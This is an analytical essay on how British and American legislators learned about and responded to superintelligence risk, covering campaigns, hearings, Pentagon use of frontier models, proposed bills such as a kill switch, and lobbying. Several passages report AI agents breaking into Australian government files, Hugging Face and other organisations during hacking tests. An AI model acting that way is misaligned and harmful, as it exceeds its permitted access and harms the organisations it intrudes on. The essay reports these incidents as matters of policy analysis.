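Politicians who publicly support the same statement can want different things from it. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, is leading the campaign in the Lords. She wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat and to invest heavily in British AI. Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included a ban. Both statements were true, but those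 parliamentarians had signed a request for binding regulation, so a minister would be mistaken to count them all as supporters of a ban.

No independent evaluation of the campaign appears to exist. We can be fairly sure of ControlAI's influence where it drafted the text or where speakers thanked it for help, but it is much harder to estimate how much it contributed to the wider change of mood. García Martínez herself partly credits that change to sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

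### Education or advocacy?

A briefing that ends with a request to sign is advocacy, and ControlAI is open about this. On its website, it invites parliamentarians to "table our bill". The briefings are also educational, because they teach true and useful things, such as how developers train a model.

García Martínez argues that legislators need advocates because MPs have only a handful of staff and no time to search for technical papers, so research seldom reaches them unless someone presents it in person. Technology companies already send lobbyists, including hundreds in Washington. She also defends ending a briefing with a request. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has tried to mention practical steps earlier, because people who hear only about an enormous problem may give up on it.

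She says advocates must tell every party the same thing, admit when a question is outside their expertise and say how certain they are. Early on, staff members and MPs warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She kept the word because she thought it reflected what the experts believed.

Her case for making a request is convincing, but her listeners may not learn enough to disagree with her. Her published talking points rely on experts who fear extinction, and she groups several objections under headings such as "misconceptions" and "defeatist views". Some of those objections are mistakes, but a serious disagreement remains, and anyone deciding whether to support a ban needs to hear both sides of it. Tarassenko told the Lords that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks superintelligence is a long way off and that language models will not lead to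 it.

CRISPY, a commenter on the 2025 post, raised a different objection. CRISPY argued that if a small group can win over officials so easily by describing a danger, lobbyists who can offer them something should do even better. Another reader replied that a committed interest group like ControlAI can also win. Both may be right, in which case it matters who else officials meet.

### Who meets ministers

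Lgonza and the co-author counted AI-related meetings in the government's published records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 between ministers and AI companies or other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of them. In that department's meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all voices from outside the industry combined.

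The count has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, so its access to ministers is not directly comparable with that of companies. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job and does not prove improper influence. Many of the meetings may have been about investment or data centres rather than superintelligence. But the records leave out informal contact and meetings with special advisers and MPs, so the true number is higher. The authors have an interest in the result, but anyone can check the public records they used.

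Parliamentarians also have less partisan sources. The House of Lords Library prepared notes for the January debate on controllable AI, including a definition of AGI. Lord Camrose, a former AI minister who supports ControlAI's campaign, praised the notes but complained that governments, companies and researchers still used "AGI" to mean very different things. He wanted an internationally accepted definition. Ministers, rather than the Library or ControlAI, would have to negotiate one on Britain's behalf, and ControlAI's staff have rarely met them.

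## Congress, AI companies and the Pentagon, 2023 to 2026

Members of the United States Congress have heard about superintelligence from the people trying to build it, whereas British parliamentarians learned about it mostly from campaigners. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee to support creating an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell described the dangers to the same subcommittee. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

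| Period | In Congress | At companies and in the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Senators attend nine closed forums | Google announces its Gemini model on the day of the last two |
| May 2024 | Four senators publish a road map | OpenAI releases GPT-4o two days earlier |
| November and December 2024 | An advisory commission proposes a race to AGI, and a House task force reports | Anthropic offers its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies |
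| June and July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Pentagon signs contracts with four AI companies |
| December 2025 | Congress orders a Pentagon committee on future AI | The Pentagon gives its staff access to Gemini |
| June 2026 | A House committee approves a bill on the federal AI standards office | An OpenAI agent opens non-public Australian government files |
| September 2026 | Members propose many bills on frontier AI and pass none | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models |

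### Closed forums and a task force

Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues ran the 2023 forums. The first brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, union leaders and researchers. More than 60 senators attended. Reporters had to stay outside, and senators had to submit questions in writing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, every guest raised a hand.

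One of the December 2023 forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios", so senators had a chance to hear about losing control of AI. The four organisers published a 31-page road map the following May. They called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left the writing of laws to the committees. On AGI, they reasonably encouraged committees to define the term better and to work out how likely and how dangerous it was, though after nine forums this amounted to a request for more study.

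In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a 24-member AI task force in February 2024. Its chairs were two Californians: Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. Obernolte said at a January 2026 hearing that the task force's December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*).

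One recommendation was to strengthen AI testing and standards. Obernolte wanted to do this by establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, in law. The White House also supported the centre's work, but a House committee did not approve his bill until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In late November House Republicans were still hoping to pass an Obernolte bill on the centre before the new Congress met on 3 January, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. The bill would provide $100 million a year. Two years after the task force's report, the measure had not become law, although it was modest and its sponsor understood it thoroughly.

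The January hearing also showed that the administration was far from wanting a treaty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that "we continue to push back against global AI governance at the UN". Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, complained that the 2026 budget cut $325 million and 500 jobs from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre.

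### A proposed race to AGI and a Pentagon committee

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are appointed by congressional leaders, made its top annual recommendation that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. Leading AI and data-centre companies would get long-term contracts, and the defence secretary would give the work the highest priority for supplies. Critics pointed out that the report offered little evidence of a similar crash programme in China.

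The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also weak because the wartime scientists knew they had to make a bomb that exploded, while a programme to build AGI would have no agreed test of success. Congress did not take up the recommendation, but any member who learned about AGI from it would have come to see AGI as something to win.

In a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), former Pentagon official Mark Beall estimated that governments might have three years left. He wanted the United States to seek an AGI treaty with China while competing with it commercially and militarily, and to prepare plans for nationalising AI development in an emergency. He partly blamed Washington's ignorance on AI researchers, many of whom had thought it dangerous to tell officials about AGI because doing so might speed up the race. He therefore wanted classified tests of what AI could do as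 a weapon and whether people could lose control of it, with the results going to members of Congress.

Beall also reported that many of the legislators, officials and executives he met believed it was too late to stop the race. This fatalism differs from ignorance, and learning more about AI's progress might even strengthen it.

Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which the president signed in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rival countries are doing, and propose how the department should adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, four weeks after the Congress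 that ordered it ends, so members defeated in the November 2026 elections will have left office by the deadline. The committee closes at the end of 2027. No findings appear to be public yet.

### The Pentagon's use of frontier models

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was buying the current models. In June and July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make the newest models available to its staff within 30 days of their public release.

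The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The newspaper later reported that the military had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. These reports do not show how much commanders relied on the model's answers or how carefully anyone checked them.

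Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When the company refused, he declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive fought over these limits in a contract dispute while diplomats in Geneva were still discussing similar limits on autonomous weapons. Congress had passed no statute that settled the matter.

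Legislators discussed the war at a House roundtable in April, and AP reported that they also asked about chatbots that handle government data, pornographic images of real people, and the electricity that AI uses. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse a lethal military order on moral grounds. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

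These were reasonable questions, but answering them all would take half a dozen committees. Members were also reacting to a decision Anthropic had already made to restrict its Mythos model to selected customers, because the model apparently could break into banks and government agencies. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place.

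### How late governments heard of incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to the Australian government. The government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. Even ministers fully briefed on how AI agents work would have known only that such a break-in was possible. They needed OpenAI to tell them that it had happened.

Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April.

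Congress did little with this information at first. On 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack. Most members had spent August away from Washington. The companies and Congress were both responsible for the delay between an incident and a political response.

The companies also decided for themselves when to stop. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September it stopped most work with its most capable models, including all other training, and shelved a release planned for October. These pauses count against the claim that companies continue "without restraint", but OpenAI also decided when each one would end. No federal safety law required the company to stop, or to show Congress that it was ready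 to restart.

Legislators cannot count on the executive branch to inform them. In September the Pentagon's chief policy adviser gave senators a classified briefing that the defence authorisation act required. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Another Republican, Jim Banks of Indiana, said it had answered all his questions. The briefing covered defence strategy rather than AI, but the Pentagon will also write the report on AGI.

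### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned after four months and gave up his shares. He wrote online that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress soon called for urgent action. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and within hours Altman and Musk said they agreed.

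Technology policy adviser Sam Silverman said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. That may be true, but researchers had testified about these dangers three years earlier. Coxon's post contained no new experiment or measurement. Legislators seem to have responded more to his resignation, which cost him money and came soon after a real attack, than to new knowledge about AI.

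Some did not believe Coxon. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own.

Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September, a plan first reported by Curi (2026) in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton and Tegmark have both warned publicly about superintelligence for years, so senators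 were invited to hear one side of the argument, though Cotra could also give a less familiar, first-hand account of an incident.

Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Senators would have learned from it what the government itself knew.

### Competing bills and the "kill switch"

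By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The proposals below concern frontier models, and their details come mainly from a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
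|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, and let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
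| Kennedy's bill | John Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch that companies control and the government does not |
| Klobuchar's draft | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with support from Ted Cruz (Republican) | Require developers to test models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency is ready |

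The kill switch was popular because people can understand it without technical training. It would work best for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, where engineers can cut off access. It would do little to stop a stolen copy or a model that the developer has released for anyone to download.

A shutdown switch would not necessarily have stopped the Hugging Face attack either. OpenAI could have shut its agents down, but it did not identify them as the attackers until a week after the attack ended. Better monitoring would probably have helped more than a switch, and a duty to report incidents quickly would have helped other potential victims. Members of Congress who understood this could have asked sponsors how anyone would know when to use the switch.

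An American reporting law would not by itself oblige a company to warn a foreign government such as Australia's. Two Democrats therefore sought international action. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a letter asking President Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for urgent talks with China on safeguards and testing. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue later that month, but they had already planned to meet, so Van Hollen may not have affected the result.

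### Johnson's case against haste

The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. In *Action, not vacation*, Stan (2026) reported that 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. They acknowledged in their letter that "reasonable minds may disagree" about the rules (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). They agreed that Congress should act but had not settled on a bill.

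Johnson opposed an emergency session to regulate AI, telling CNN that if Congress held one, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to meet the heads of AI companies instead, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, disagreed and called for a special session.

Johnson was right that emergency laws can be bad. Four days was too little time to examine a licensing system or a ban. But his argument about China applies much better to a long pause in development than to a rule about reporting break-ins, which would take little of an engineer's time. The administration was also helping China more directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved Chinese buyers for nearly 880,000 Nvidia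 and AMD chips, though none had been shipped by then. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released those records only on 19 November, so most members could not have used them to question Johnson's argument in September.

Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. The kill switch was still a proposal in December.

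### The White House accord

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord left room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to regulate itself.

Auditors may find AI companies hard to oversee. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also reports that the systems are doing more work on their own, with less transparency about their reasoning. An auditor who depends on the company for access cannot easily press for more, and a voluntary accord gives the auditor no legal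 power to insist.

### After the November election

The Democrats won both houses on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result is not clearly a mandate to regulate superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists jobs, electricity bills and children's safety among the concerns candidates raised.

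The old disputes resumed before the new members arrived. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The two had written the original bill together, so both knew it well. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI helps to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

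Members also disagreed about who should study AI. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. A joint committee could hire specialists, as the Office of Technology Assessment once did, and spare members from hearing the same introductory testimony in separate committees. But select committees often cannot send bills to the floor. Without that power, this one could produce only a list of recommendations, as the forums and the task force did.

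Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader, and Schumer has not said whether he supports one. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select committee because it would take over part of their committees' work. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use contacts in industry and intelligence to tell Congress quickly what caused an incident. The caucus is informal, so it will still depend on what companies choose to tell it.

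From 3 January the Democrats can also use subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations members have promised. WilmerHale expects questions about the use of AI in war planning and about changes at the federal testing centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. A subpoena could reveal incidents that no general briefing on AI would cover.

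On 1 December, in its last month in power, the Republican House majority held a hearing on how AI improves American lives (the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). A year earlier, another Republican-led House subcommittee had studied AI and biological threats, although the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) records one member asking, "What about the good parts?"

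### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The AI industry has spent millions on lobbyists, advertisements and events. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and other companies publicly welcome sensible rules but have sometimes warned privately against measures they consider too burdensome. Anthropic has often asked for stricter rules than its competitors have.

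The same division appeared in the elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections without coordinating with candidates. Investors and technology executives who oppose strict AI rules had promised it more than $100 million when it started in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Hindustan Times reported that industry groups mostly supported candidates in one-sided races, and that their efforts sometimes cancelled each other out.

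Such spending is unlikely to have changed many results, and candidates who had promised regulation still won, including Scott Wiener, who had written several of California's AI laws. Money could still influence sitting members who fear becoming the next target, but that would be hard to prove because nobody records the bills that members decide not to sponsor. After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

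*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a political advice program that one of Jeffries's staff built largely with Claude. In September it recommended hearings "rather than a bill", and suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material.

### Ignorance, disagreement or lack of time

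Some members knew little about AI, and a few preferred not to learn more. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee because "it would be a waste" for the member's own staff to learn a great deal about AI. But this explains little about why bills stalled. Obernolte, Lieu and the physicist Bill Foster know far more about technology than most members, and none of them has got a law on frontier models through Congress. Members also lacked information about particular incidents and government decisions, which often reached them weeks or months late.

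Lack of time explains Congress's inaction on AI in September 2026 better than its inaction in earlier years. *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026) describes a brief session followed by campaigning until mid-November. But by then, more than three years had passed since Altman asked for a licensing agency. Leaders also choose how to use the time they have, and Johnson planned a vote in that session on a narrow bill about data centres.

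Congress can act on AI when enough members agree. Cruz and Klobuchar, who both wanted a bill on catastrophic risks in 2026, had earlier sponsored the Take It Down Act. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. The act became law in May 2025, less than a year after they introduced it, and only two House members voted against it. Members could agree that the pictures were harmful without knowing how an image generator works.

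Chip exports also brought the parties together. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, measures attached to it can become law quickly, even in a crowded session.

Disagreement is therefore the main explanation. The parties differ on how much to restrict companies, Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to ban superintelligence or only require reports, and both parties have to decide whether a federal law should replace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but that did not settle what a federal law should override. According to AP's summary, the White House's March 2026 legislative framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education, so a bill limited to those subjects would not address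 the danger that worried Coxon.

The election reduced the disagreement but did not end it. If all 56 Senate Democrats vote together, they will still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes the bill, Democrats will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him. The president would have to negotiate any treaty, and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat to approve it.
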